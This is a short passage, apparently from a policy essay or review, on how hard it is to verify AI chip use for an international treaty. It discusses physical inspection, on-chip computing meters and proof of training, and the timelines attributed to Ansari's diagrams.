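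The ratings for inspection also give little indication of whether inspectors could establish what the chips had computed. One of Ansari's diagrams groups physical inspection with on-chip computing meters and proof of training in a package for verifying a multilateral treaty. It puts the whole package six to eight or more years away, although inspections could begin now. If governments set up an inspectorate today, it could therefore spend years counting chips before it had all these tools.
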